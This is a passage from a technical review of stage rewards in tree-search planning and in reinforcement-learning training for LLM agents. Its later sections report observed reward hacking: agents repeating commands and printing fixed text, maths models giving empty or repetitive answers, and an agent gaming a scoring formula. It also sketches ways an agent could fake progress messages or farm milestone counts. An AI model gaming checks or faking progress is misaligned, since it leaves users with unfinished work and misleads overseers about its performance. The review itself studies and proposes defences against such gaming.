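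Shaping can also help such a planner, for the same reason. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) tested it in online planning, where an agent alternates between planning a few steps and acting. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the full state and has to act on probabilities. In the test problem, RockSample, the agent moves around a grid of good and bad rocks. It earns 10 points for sampling a good rock or leaving the grid, and loses 10 for sampling a bad rock.

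With a short horizon, the agent tended to leave whenever it could, because leaving earned a certain 10 points and the good rocks were beyond the horizon. Eck and colleagues tried three potentials. One rewarded the agent for becoming more certain about the rocks, another for being close to a rock it was unsure about, and the third for becoming certain about the rocks before leaving. All three increased the true reward at the shortest horizons, and none did significantly worse than no shaping at any horizon. The third did much better than the others because it directly discouraged early exits.

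Eck and colleagues also state that maximising the shaped reward still maximises the original one. This is consistent with their results only if it refers to planning over the full length of the task, because within a short horizon, shaping improved the agent's decisions by changing them.

RockSample also shows that a final reward can be too attractive. The agent left early because it could collect the 10 points without doing the rest of the work. A data-science agent with a large W and a weak submission check would have a similar incentive to submit a poor file as soon as possible.

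### When a different reward works better

Sorg and colleagues argue that a planner with limited computation may do better with a reward that isn't potential-based. They separate the designer's reward, which measures success, from the reward that the agent uses to plan. The best planning reward is the one that leads that particular agent to score highest on the designer's reward.

A potential over states gives the same total reward to any two routes that start and end in the same states, whereas a general reward can penalise a route that passes close to danger. This matters in UCT because the value of a branch is an average that includes bad moves from early in the search, which can make a good branch look poor. Scoring only the last state does little to correct this.

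They tested the idea on mazes of 25 squares, with eight pits and the goal in the corner opposite the start. The designer's reward was 1 for reaching the goal, and falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start. The agent used UCT with 100 sampled trajectories per decision. A learning algorithm gradually adjusted the planning reward to increase the designer's reward. One version could set a separate reward for every move, while the other could adjust only a potential.

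When rewards could be chosen freely, the agent became nearly optimal at every planning depth tested, from 1 to 15. When they had to be based on potentials, it did worse at depth 15 than at depth 5. At depth 5, a learned potential worked better than the true value of each state, so the exact chance of finishing isn't always the best basis for stage rewards in a limited search. But the advantage of freely chosen rewards depends on how the search is limited. If a planner examines every possibility up to its horizon, using the true value as the potential fully corrects for the short horizon, and no other reward can do better.

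These results weaken the case for requiring policy invariance. Retained credit could help a search with a small budget, even though it would mislead one with unlimited time. But the learning algorithm tuned its rewards over tens of thousands of steps in a tiny maze, using the designer's true reward as the standard. Nobody has tuned the rewards in MCTS-Shaped this way, and each trial on a data-science task takes far more computation than a move in a maze.

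A reward tuned for one agent may also be wrong for another. If a designer switches to a stronger model that finishes the task more often, or doubles the search budget, the best stage rewards will probably change. Smaller stage rewards are a reasonable starting point in both cases, because the search is more likely to reach the final reward without them.

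## Passing stage rewards up the tree

Backup uses each stage reward to update the value of every node above the one that earned it. The wrong backup rule can lead a search to repeat easy stages instead of attempting hard ones, even when the stages and reward amounts are well chosen.

### What MCTS-Shaped passes up

MCTS-Shaped runs the stage check at the new node, without simulating any further, and averages the node's immediate reward into the value of every ancestor. When selecting the next node, it adds the usual UCT exploration bonus to these values.

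Suppose a new node completes a stage worth 1 point. If its parent has had one earlier visit, with a reward of 0, the parent's value rises to 0.5. The value of an ancestor near the root with 99 earlier visits and an average reward of 0.2 rises only to 0.208. A single reward therefore affects the choice between nearby nodes much more than the choice between the main branches.

Chittepu and colleagues call this a best-first search with an exploration bonus. A best-first search keeps a list of all the nodes it could expand and always picks the one with the best score. MCTS-Shaped also scores each node without looking ahead, but it works down from the root by comparing averages, so it can miss a high-scoring node whose ancestors have low averages.

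They chose this design because simulation required too many resources, and they recommend short simulations when the budget allows. They also considered training a model to predict the value of each state, as the developers of the Go program AlphaGo did. This would be difficult because the model would have to account for the tables and fitted models in the state.

Scoring the new node directly can work well if the score is informative. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) tests this in chess by replacing random simulated games with the position score from an existing chess program. With only 100 rounds of search, this version scored 85.5% against ordinary UCT with 10,000 rounds (counting a draw as half a win). But even with 50,000 rounds, it was only about as strong as a conventional search that looked two moves ahead using the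 same scores.

A stage reward is much less informative than a chess score. Cleaning and feature engineering usually take several calls, and every call before the last earns 0. A node one call away from completing a stage therefore looks the same as a node where the agent has made no progress.

The paper is also ambiguous about what the search averages. Its general description of MCTS defines a node's value as the expected total reward from that node onward, but its implementation details refer to immediate reward. The two can rank branches differently, so anyone who reuses the published code should check which one it averages.

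### Repeated payments in different branches

The once-per-trajectory rule prevents an agent from earning the same reward twice on one path, but the search can still collect it many times across the tree. Suppose, in an example that isn't from the paper, that the agent has loaded both files and the search is comparing two branches, P1 and P2. The next stage is combining the tables, which earns 1 point, followed by cleaning.

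- In P1, the first node earns 0. Its child combines the tables and earns 1. Three grandchildren each fill the gaps in one column, but other gaps remain, so they earn 0.
- In P2, the first node also earns 0. Two of its children each combine the tables in a different way, and both earn 1.

If the search averages immediate rewards, P1's value is 1/5 (0.2) and P2's is 2/3 (0.67). The search therefore prefers P2, where it has completed the easy stage twice, to P1, where it has started on the hard stage.

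If the search averages path totals instead, each node passes up the sum of the rewards on the path to it. P1's five nodes have totals of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.8, while P2's three nodes still average 0.67. P1 now has the higher value, but P2 gets a larger exploration bonus because it has had fewer visits. The search visits P2 next if the exploration weight is 1, and P1 if it is 0.5.

An average of immediate rewards measures how many stages a branch completes per visit, so it favours the parts of a task where stages are quick. For example, an agent that completes the first three stages in three calls has an average of 1. If it then needs four calls for cleaning and four for feature engineering, its average falls to 5/11, or 0.45, even though it has completed two more stages. The average of its path totals rises from 2 to 3.27.

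The repetition ends because the search adds only a few children to each node and has to go deeper once it has tried them all. P2's average then falls as its cleaning steps earn 0. However, every other node that has loaded both files offers the same reward, so a search with a small budget could use much of it on this repetition.

Removing duplicates would help when two children produce the same combined table under different names, because the program can compare the tables and keep only one child. But the agents usually proposed distinct actions at each node, so exact copies may be rare. If two different tables both pass the stage check, the program can't safely discard either, because one may be a better basis for the later stages.

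### Mean, maximum or path total

The search can also back up the highest path total found below a node instead of an average. The table compares three backup rules on the same example. The fourth column adds a node to P1 that completes the cleaning, and the last column adds three more children to P2 that combine the tables.

| Backup rule | P1 | P2 | P1 after cleaning | P2 with five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
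| Mean of immediate rewards | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Mean of path totals | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Maximum of path totals | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With immediate rewards, P1 still looks worse than P2 after the agent has cleaned the data. Averaging path totals corrects this, but five copies of the easy stage are enough to raise P2's value above the value P1 had before the cleaning. If the maximum is used instead, extra copies have no effect, and a branch's value rises only when the agent gets further.

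The maximum also suits an agent that acts alone and needs only one good trajectory. If a branch contains one excellent continuation and nine poor ones, the agent can use the excellent one, whereas an average counts all ten. Ramanujan and colleagues found that averaging can make a search use a lot of computation to recover from poor early choices. They suggest that other backup rules may work better, but they studied two-player games and left designing such a rule to later work.

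The main weakness of using the maximum is that a single error can mislead the whole search. If a stage check wrongly passes one node, the false total can set the value of every ancestor until another node scores higher. An average dilutes the error with each further visit. Noise in the cross-validation scores causes a similar problem, because the maximum tends to favour a model with a score inflated by chance.

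*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014) describes a method called Flat-UCB that allows for noisy rewards. It gives each leaf an upper bound, which is its average reward plus a margin that shrinks with repeated visits, and passes the highest bound up the tree. A leaf that scored well by luck loses its advantage as the search revisits it. This doesn't help when a stage check makes the same error every time, because repeated visits return the same false reward. Flat-UCB can also be slow, since its guarantee gets exponentially weaker as the tree gets deeper.

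The maximum of path totals seems the best of the three for a task with reliable checks and tools that always give the same output for the same input. The mean of path totals is safer if the checks are weak. This is a judgment from the examples, since Chittepu and colleagues didn't compare backup rules.

### Which trajectory to return

The rule for choosing the final trajectory is separate from the backup rule. A common choice is to return the trajectory with the highest reward. *ToolTree*, a tree-search planner for agents that use tools, chooses its final plan this way. When stages earn rewards, the highest-scoring trajectory may be unfinished.

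In the failed MCTS-Shaped run on Spaceship Titanic, the most promising trajectory stopped after 19 calls, just after the data split. At 1 point per stage, its total is 6. If no other trajectory got further, a system that returned the trajectory with the highest total would give the user two clean tables but no predictions.

Choosing the final trajectory by immediate reward would be even worse. The final call in that trajectory earned 1 point for the split, the same as the call that loaded the training data. If the depth penalty grows by 0.1 per level, the split scores 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, while loading the training data in the first call scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The system would therefore return a trajectory with a single tool call. (This calculation isn't in the paper, which doesn't specify how MCTS-Shaped chooses its final trajectory.) A search that backs up immediate rewards needs a different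 score for the final choice.

Following the highest-valued branch down from the root repeats any mistake in the backup. In the earlier example, this rule would choose P2 if the search averaged immediate rewards. Returning the most visited leaf can also go wrong if the search spent most of its visits repeating an easy stage.

Hierarchical MCTS considers only complete trajectories and returns the highest-valued solution to the final subtask. This rule is safer for a user who needs a finished product, although it still depends on the final check. The paper doesn't explain how solutions get different values when the search checks only whether it has solved each subtask. The cross-validation score would be a natural way to rank them.

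If no trajectory is complete, the system can report the failure and separately show the furthest one, labeled as unfinished. It could also reserve part of the budget to finish that trajectory. In the failed run, each of the four remaining stages needed only one successful call, so the agent may have been four calls away from a table of predictions. The published trace doesn't show why the search didn't continue from there.

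### Partial rewards that hide the full reward

In a 2007 paper, Coquelin and Munos used an artificial problem called the D-chain to show how badly partial rewards can mislead UCT. The agent can stop or continue at each of D steps. It earns 1 − (d + 1)/D if it stops after continuing d times, and 1 if it continues all D times.

With D = 10, stopping at once earns 0.9, stopping after one step earns 0.8, and stopping after nine steps earns 0. Only an agent that continues ten times gets the full reward. These rewards follow the definition in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024). The text and figure caption of the original paper differ by one step.

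UCT favors stopping at the root because stopping has an average reward of 0.9, while continuing averages at most 0.8 until the search finds the full reward. The search continues only when the exploration bonus for continuing exceeds the bonus for stopping by at least 0.1. The same happens at the next step, where stopping earns 0.8 and continuing averages at most 0.7, and so on down the chain.

These obstacles compound. Let m_d be the number of visits to the node that the agent reaches by continuing d times. Before UCT can reach the full reward, the counts have to satisfy

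m_{d−1} ≥ exp( m_d / (2D²) )

With D = 32, a node with 131,072 visits must have a parent with at least e⁶⁴ visits, or about 6 × 10²⁷, and that parent's own parent must have more than e^(10²⁴). Coquelin and Munos call UCT over-optimistic because it explores too little and can take a very long time to find a good branch that looked bad at first.

They also analysed polynomial UCT, which enlarges the exploration bonus by replacing its logarithm with a square root. Each parent then needs at least (m_d/D²)² visits. Repeating this step up the chain gives a number that grows extremely fast, but they made an error in calculating it. Each squaring also squares the divisor, which they let grow too slowly. Near the end of the chain the counts are small, so dividing by D² and squaring makes them smaller.

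Orseau and Munos fixed this by starting the argument further up the chain. Each node needs at least twice as many visits as the next one down, so the counts eventually become large enough for the squaring to begin. They also extended the result to the search rule that AlphaGo and its successors use, assuming the program gives both actions equal prior probability.

The table applies their formulas to a chain with D = 32. For comparison, a breadth-first search, which visits nodes level by level, would need at most about 8.6 billion visits in a full binary tree of that depth.

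| Search rule | Minimum number of rounds to find the full reward |
|---|---|
| Polynomial UCT | About 10^308 |
| AlphaGo-style search (exploration constant c = 2) | About 10^157,826 |
| UCT | Far more than e^(10²⁴) |

The corrected bounds are much weaker for short chains. For polynomial UCT with D = 20, the 2007 paper gave a minimum of 10^156,837 rounds, but the corrected formula gives 2. The true number may be far higher, but that is no longer proven. Some worked examples in the 2024 paper also exceed the values given by its formulas. For polynomial UCT with D = 25, it reports 2^1024, but the formula gives 2^16.

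### When the worst case matters

The D-chain is an extreme case because every correct step lowers the reward for stopping. Stage rewards normally increase as the agent gets closer to finishing. The closest match in data science would be a task where a quick, careless submission scores well and each correct change lowers the score until the last one is in place.

Orseau and Munos also point out an easy way around the problem. If the task is deterministic, a search gains nothing by visiting the same finished trajectory twice. A program that never revisits finished trajectories would try every stopping point once and find the full reward within D + 1 trajectories, or 33 for D = 32. To rule this out, they suggest treating the tree as infinite, so there is always something new to try below each stopping point. A language model may come close to producing such a tree, since it can write many slightly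 different versions of the same poor submission.

In some tasks, missing the full reward hardly matters. With D = 32, stopping at once earns about 0.97, so a user who values the result at 0.97 loses only 3%. The loss is much greater if the partial reward is credit for completing stages and an unfinished task is useless to the user.

Ramanujan and colleagues found that UCT works well on artificial game trees where winning depends on a few critical moves, although the time it needs grows exponentially with the depth of those moves. An agent's task may likewise have only a few decisions that matter. The lower bounds are therefore a poor estimate of how long a typical search will take, but they rule out relying on UCT to recover quickly from misleading rewards.

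A larger exploration bonus isn't a good general solution. Coquelin and Munos designed one that grows exponentially with the number of levels left below a node. It avoids the extreme delays of UCT, but near the root it makes the search try both actions almost equally for a very long time, even when every reward is 0 in one branch and 1 in the other.

### Using stages to restart the search

*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) uses signs of progress without adding them to a node's value. It starts from Levin tree search (LTS), in which a policy gives each action a probability. A node's score is the sum of 1/π over every node on its path, including itself, where π is the probability of reaching each of those nodes under the policy. LTS visits the node with the lowest score first, and a node's score is also the maximum number of visits LTS needs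 to reach it.

For example, suppose a task takes 20 steps and the policy gives the right action a probability of 0.7 each time. The cost of the solution is about 4,175, so LTS finds it within 4,175 visits. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

Rerooting treats every visited node as the start of another LTS search. The program divides its effort among these searches in proportion to their weights. Orseau and colleagues use the term "clue" for a sign that the search may be on the right path, such as a completed subtask. A clue at a node gives the search starting there a larger share of the effort, while the original search from the root keeps its own share.

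In the 20-step example, suppose the agent finds a clue after ten correct steps, and the root and the clue both have a weight of 1. Searching either half of the task alone would take at most about 116 visits. Because the two searches share the effort equally, the program needs at most twice that, or about 231 visits. If it also finds nine misleading clues with the same weight, the limit rises to 11 times the figure for one half, or about 1,272 visits, which is less than a third of the limit without clues.

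This approach limits the damage that misleading rewards can do. Orseau and colleagues prove that rerooting takes at most the LTS guarantee times the total weight of all visited nodes, divided by the weight of the root. On the D-chain, they use each partial reward as a weight and give both actions equal probability. The total weight is then at most (D + 1)/2, which gives a limit of (D + 1) · 2^D visits. For D = 32, the limit is about 142 billion visits, which is about 16 times the limit for breadth-first search but far fewer than UCT needs.

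The same partial rewards can also help with rerooting. If the solution is 32 levels deep and lies below the stopping point halfway down the chain, the program can start a new search from that point, which lowers the limit to about 4.3 million visits.

A single misleading reward can slow down an AlphaGo-style search. Suppose one branch has a reward of 0.5 just below the root, and the other has the full reward 20 levels deep. By the formulas from Orseau and colleagues, an AlphaGo-style search needs at least 69 billion rounds, while rerooting needs at most 3.1 million. This assumes that every visit through the first branch collects the 0.5 again, as happens with path totals. If the search averaged immediate rewards, each zero below that node would dilute the misleading reward. MCTS-Shaped may therefore recover from a false early reward faster than a search that averages path totals, although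 it is worse at recognising progress.

A program that keeps finding new clues and gives them all the same weight may still never reach the solution. This could happen with stage rewards, because hundreds of branches may complete the same easy stage. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving the kth clue a weight of 1/k. A thousand clues, counting the root as the first, then have a total weight of about 7.5, so they can multiply the LTS limit by at most 7.5.

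A designer could use the stages of MCTS-Shaped as clues for the search and choose the final trajectory by its outcome alone. A faked stage would then waste part of the search budget but add no credit to an unfinished trajectory. The language model's probabilities for its proposed actions could serve as the policy, although the guarantee is useful only if the model gives the right actions a reasonable probability.

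Orseau and colleagues describe their comparisons with MCTS as illustrative and don't claim that rerooting is better for reward-based tasks in general. Their guarantees cover only deterministic tasks, which excludes tools that return different results from one call to the next. The paper leaves tests on real applications to future work.

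## What happens when stage rewards are used to train the model

A flaw in a stage reward can persist after the search ends if developers use the reward to train a model. They can use the values in a search tree as training labels or reward the model directly for each stage during training.

### From search values to training labels

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on search trees to predict how well a partial trajectory will turn out. The tasks were shopping on a simulated website, household chores and science experiments in text-based worlds. From each new node, the agent played several trajectories to the end, and the search averaged their outcome rewards and passed the average back up the tree. The reward model then learned to predict each node's value.

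The reward model works well as a guide. When it picked the best of five attempts, the average score across nine kinds of task rose from 52.7 to 61.5, although it was trained on only three of them. When an untrained model did the picking, the average was 52.1. The reward model also raised the score of a much larger agent by 12.6 points.

These labels come from outcomes, but the same procedure would also turn stage rewards into labels. Suppose a search rewards an agent for deleting every column with a missing value. The node after the deletion gets a high value, so the reward model learns to score such deletions highly. Xia and colleagues also discard nodes with few visits because the values of those nodes are unreliable. A search visits high-valued nodes most often, so this filter would tend to keep nodes where the agent exploited the stage reward.

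A reward model that works on new tasks and with other agents would carry the flaw to them as well. Fixing the original check wouldn't help until the developers relabelled the trees and retrained the reward model. But the agent would be unchanged, so they could also stop using the reward model.

### From a rare exploit to a habit

Reinforcement learning changes the agent. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model try the same task several times, then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

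As an invented example, suppose 2% of attempts exploit a weak check, and each round of training doubles the odds that an attempt does so. The share that exploit it reaches about 40% after five rounds and 95% after ten. In a search without training, it stays at 2%. If the designer repairs the check after ten rounds and samples 50 new attempts, about 49 from the untrained model will not try the exploit, compared with only two or three from the trained model.

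Training on stage rewards can change a model's behaviour quickly. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used two rewards to train models to solve mathematics problems. A process reward model scored each step of the solution, and for a tenth of the problems a program also checked the final answer. At training step 361 of a run with doubled process rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the program still marked as correct, and by step 365 its accuracy had collapsed.

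When the reward was withheld from repetitive solutions, the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed. A search with a fixed model can also find a new exploit after a repair, but only among the attempts the model already makes.

### Partial credit for machine-learning programs

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, one at a time. The model writes a short plan and a complete program in one go, and the system runs the program. An outcome reward gives the same score to a program that crashes while loading the data and one whose only mistake is saving its predictions in the wrong place.

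To distinguish them, a second copy of the model inserts print statements into the program before it runs. The instructions list seven messages, including "loaded data", "trained model" and "predicted test labels". A failed program earns −10, plus 0.1 for each message found in its output. A program with a valid submission earns its competition score instead, generally between −1 and 1. Because a program normally stops when it crashes, it can't print the later messages without getting through the earlier steps. This has much the same effect as an order gate.

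With these amounts, the agent has little reason to settle for partial credit. If each message counts once, an unfinished program earns at most −9.3. A program that scores −1 when it works and −10 when it doesn't has a higher average as soon as it works 7.8% of the time. (This calculation isn't in the paper.)

An exception can arise when a lower competition score is better, because Yang and colleagues reverse the score's sign. In a competition to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the untrained model scored 11.48 when it worked within AIDE, the early tree-search agent. A submission with that score would earn −11.48, less than a program that crashes immediately.

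Yang and colleagues compared training with and without partial credit on three tasks. With partial credit, average scores rose faster and levelled off sooner, and training runs failed less often to produce any valid submission. They report training curves rather than final scores for this comparison, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The full method had the best result on eight of the 12 tasks and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, by 22% on average. But the method also included two other changes, and the larger model had no training on these tasks.

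The main protection against faked progress is that training never changes the copy of the model that inserts the messages. Yang and colleagues explain that an agent that inserted its own messages would have an incentive to print them without doing the work. However, they instruct the copy to leave the rest of the program unchanged, and they describe no filter for the agent's own print statements. If the agent printed "trained model" without training anything, the system might still give it 0.1. They report no case of this. A simple defence would be to add a random code to each inserted message after the agent has finished writing, and count only the messages with that code.

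The paper also does not specify whether a repeated message counts again. Programs often print their training loss, one of the seven messages, after every pass through the data. If every copy counted, a program that made 100 passes and then crashed would earn at least 0, as much as many valid submissions earn. Counting each message only once would prevent this.

Even with a sound reward, training can favour shortcuts when many programs run in parallel, because fast programs finish first and supply more of the training examples. If the model chose a one-second program and a 100-second program equally often, the fast one would contribute 100 times as many updates. On one task, the agent settled on a simple model that ran in under a second, although slower programs scored higher. Yang and colleagues corrected for this bias by multiplying each update by the program's running time. The agent then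 found slower and better solutions, though its running times still tended to fall.

### Milestones for phone agents

In the previous example, the designer wrote the list of stages. ADMIRE, the method in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), instead derives them from the agent's own successes. It trains agents that operate a phone by looking at the screen, tapping and typing.

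When the agent first completes a task, GPT-4o reads the successful run and lists the essential steps as milestones, leaving out detours. It replaces details with placeholders, so a milestone might be "Input <Name> as the note name". If a later success uses a better route, GPT-4o revises the list.

A small language model then compares a description of each action with the next milestone. If the similarity is above 0.75, the program counts the milestone as reached and moves on to the next one, so the agent has to reach the milestones in order. On 500 pairs of actions and milestones that people had labelled, this comparison was right 81.3% of the time. GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time but took 780 seconds instead of 11.

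The reward depends on whether the run succeeded:

- In a successful run, every step earns 1 for the outcome, and only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra.
- In a failed run, every step earns a share of the fraction of milestones reached, and the steps that reach one earn a bonus.

Zheng and colleagues multiply the milestone rewards by a weight that starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% each epoch (round of training). Suppose a failed run reaches two of four milestones. At the starting weight, each step earns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A step that reaches a milestone with a similarity of 0.8 earns another 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. If the agent can reach each milestone only once, no step in a failed run can earn more than 0.45, well below the reward of 1 for success.

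The published pseudocode doesn't enforce that limit. After the agent reaches the last milestone, the program keeps comparing its actions with that milestone and adds to the count each time one matches. With four milestones and a limit of 20 steps, an agent that reached them all in its first four steps could repeat the last action 16 times. The count would then be 20 for only four milestones, and the final step would earn more than 1.5 even if the task had failed. The actual code may prevent this, and Zheng and colleagues report no agent that did it. The problem would be fixed if the program moved past the last milestone after the first match.

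Comparing descriptions is also weaker than checking the phone. Zheng and colleagues tested a rival method in which GPT-4o judges each step from screenshots. GPT-4o's instructions include an example of an agent that describes tapping "Add" but taps "Delete". ADMIRE's text comparison would accept that step if the description matched the milestone. Because milestones contain placeholders, typing the wrong name can also still match "Input <Name>".

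#### Results and ablations

On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the 7-billion-parameter agent completed 32.8% of tasks before this training. Outcome rewards raised this to 39.7%, the GPT-4o judge to 36.2% and ADMIRE to 44.0%. Of the 21 hard tasks, the agent completed three (14.3%) before training, two (9.5%) with outcome rewards and four (19.0%) with ADMIRE. These counts are too small to be more than weak evidence about long tasks.

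Zheng and colleagues also tested changes to the method one at a time. Removing the progress reward from failed runs lowered success rates the most. Adding it to successful runs lowered them too, perhaps because it made the critical steps stand out less. Both results support giving the progress reward only in failed runs.

Updating the milestones mattered less for this agent. It averaged 52.2% across AndroidWorld and a second benchmark with a fixed list written by people, and 52.6% with ADMIRE. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter agent benefited more, averaging 42.0% with the fixed list and 44.3% with ADMIRE. On a note-deletion task, an agent with four fixed milestones usually reached none after the second, because it had learned a different route.

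ADMIRE has no milestones for a task until the agent has completed it once. By the end of training, 92.7% of the tasks had milestones, so the agent got no partial credit on the remaining 7.3%, where it needed help most. A designer could write initial milestones for those tasks by hand and replace them after the first success.

### Gaming that researchers observed

Zheng and colleagues cite reward hacking as a reason to avoid judges that score every step, but they don't measure it. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) measures it in agents trained to repair software and work in a computer terminal. The agent first writes a plan, and a stronger model translates it into stages with exact conditions in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check. Code tests some of the conditions, and a language model judges the rest.

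They warn that an agent could fool the judge. If a stage requires repeated attempts to fix a problem and test the result, the agent could simply run the same test command several times. They therefore added a penalty for individual tool calls that appear to be for show, such as:

- running the same command a third time in a row
- running commands that do nothing, such as a short wait
- printing fixed text
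- repeating a command within a stage without having changed anything

In a test of the penalty, a 9-billion-parameter model trained without it learned to print fixed text and repeat commands that only read files. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than it had before training, while the model trained with the penalty almost never repeated them. The model trained without the penalty solved 49.4% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% for the model trained with it.

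The general behaviour was observed, while the repeated test command is an illustration of the risk. The model that gamed its stage rewards still improved on the untrained model, which solved 44.0% of the issues. A designer who looked only at the success rate might have thought the training was working well.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar decline in an agent that edits videos. A judge rewarded good working habits, such as inspecting the video and reflecting on the result. After 30 updates, the process reward was still rising but the outcome reward had begun to fall. The paper suggests that the agent overused these habits and ran out of steps for the editing itself. It did worse than an agent trained with outcome rewards alone on every type of task but one. Each habit was useful in moderation, so checking whether it was genuine might not have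 caught the problem.

### Penalties that can't be farmed

The tool-call reward in Wang and colleagues' system is either −1 or 0, so an agent can avoid a penalty but can't increase its total by making more calls. If each useful-looking call earned a positive reward, the agent could increase its total by adding calls.

Penalties don't tell the agent what to do next, so the system still needs stage or outcome rewards. The rules can also punish sensible behaviour, such as waiting for a server to start. An agent could probably avoid the rule against repeated commands by making a trivial change, such as adding a comment to a file, before each repetition. Cheng and colleagues tried and failed to stop repetitive solutions, which is a reason to expect that kind of evasion.

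*CAPO* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning. A language model identifies the wrong steps in a solution, and training makes those steps less likely without penalising the correct ones. An agent can't earn credit by adding correct but useless steps, but it could still benefit from hiding an error from the language model that checks them.

### Stage rewards that depend on success

A designer can also make the stage reward larger when the whole task succeeds. Wang and colleagues give 1 for a solved task and −1 for a failed one. They then add or subtract 0.5 for each stage's result if the task succeeded, and 0.2 if it failed:

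| | Stage passed | Stage failed |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task failed | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A step that breaks a tool-call rule earns at most −1. Otherwise, any step in a solved task earns more than any step in a failed one, so an agent can't make up for failing the task by passing more stages. The agent also can't earn stage rewards by writing an easy plan, because the planning phase gets only the outcome reward.

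The smaller weight gives less protection than it seems to. Like many versions of GRPO, this one subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose every attempt fails, half of the steps in a stage earn −0.8 and the other half earn −1.2. The average is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2, they would be the same. The weight therefore limits stage rewards only when a group includes both successes and failures. (This calculation isn't in the paper.)

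ADMIRE rescales its rewards in a similar way. When every attempt in a group fails and all the actions have a valid format, only the milestone rewards remain, and rescaling cancels out their weight. Gradually reducing the weight therefore has no effect in those groups, which may be why removing the reduction did no harm in Zheng and colleagues' tests. In the video-editing experiments, reducing the weight to exactly zero between updates 20 and 30 did help, and at zero there is no milestone reward left to rescale.

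A search can take back all the stage rewards from failed runs. Doing the same in training would be stricter, but the model would then learn nothing from a group in which every attempt failed.

### Valuing a path by its weakest step

Reinforcement learning normally values a step by adding up the rewards that follow it, so many high-scoring steps can make up for a serious error. Cheng and colleagues found that models exploit this. In their mathematics training, steps that set out an approach scored well, while steps that tried to solve the problem sometimes scored badly, so the model learned to discuss the problem without solving it.

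They replaced the sum with the minimum, a rule known as min-form credit assignment. If r_1 to r_n are the scores of the steps and w is the step with the lowest score, the value of step t is:

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score, because each helped lead to it. Later steps get no credit or blame. Adding more good steps raises the sum of the scores but can't raise the minimum. For example, a solution with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 has a sum of 1.5 and a minimum of 0.4, while a padded solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a sum of 2.8 and a minimum of 0.1.

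This made a large difference. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. The scores for the minimum and for correct answers alone come from the best version saved during training.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores | About 30% by step 80 |
| Minimum step score | 49.3% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
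| Minimum step score, plus answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

Training with the sum of the step scores collapsed at training step 25. Training with the minimum score remained stable for more than 200 training steps, but the model began to game the scores at training step 270. It wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or nothing, and the reward model scored these highly because it did not detect that no solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues saw such gaming in every run that relied only on the reward model. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

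The advantage of combining the two rewards is less certain than the table suggests, because most of it comes from one set of problems, AMC23, where the combined method scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. On the other four sets, the combined method averaged 46.0% and the other two averaged 45.4% and 45.3%. But the combined method also had the best average with two other models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

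Min-form credit doesn't transfer easily to stages that an agent either passes or fails. If the minimum covers all ten stages of MCTS-Shaped, it stays at 0 until the agent has passed every one, so the reward is sparse again. If it covers only the stages attempted so far, an agent can pass the first one, stop and keep a perfect score. The rule is more useful for graded scores, such as a measure of how much useful information each stage preserves. It would also need a separate reward for finishing.

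### Are sparse rewards safer?

The case for using only outcome rewards is that the designer has fewer checks to get right. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that each added reward gives the model something new to exploit. The experiments also support using outcome rewards alone. The video-editing agent did better with only outcome rewards on most types of task, and Cheng and colleagues found that training on correct answers alone was stable. They add that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

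But an outcome reward can still lead to shortcuts. In one competition, Yang and colleagues asked their agent to find the phrase in a tweet that best conveys its sentiment. With outcome rewards alone, the agent learned to write out the scoring formula and search each test tweet for the phrase that scored best, without using machine learning. They regard this as exploiting the evaluation. A user who only wanted the phrases might accept this if they were good, but the agent hadn't done the task described in the instructions. In ML-Tool-Bench, the check on the final submission was also weak.

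The other objection is that models learn slowly from sparse rewards. With step scores, Cheng and colleagues reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on software tasks with outcome rewards alone, it improved for the first 15 steps but was back near its starting level by step 20. With all three kinds of reward, it kept improving for 30 steps.

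They also followed one terminal task, writing chess rules as search patterns, through the training of a larger model. The original model and the first two saved versions all failed the task, but the share of stages they passed rose from two of eight to four of seven and then five of six. The final version solved the task.

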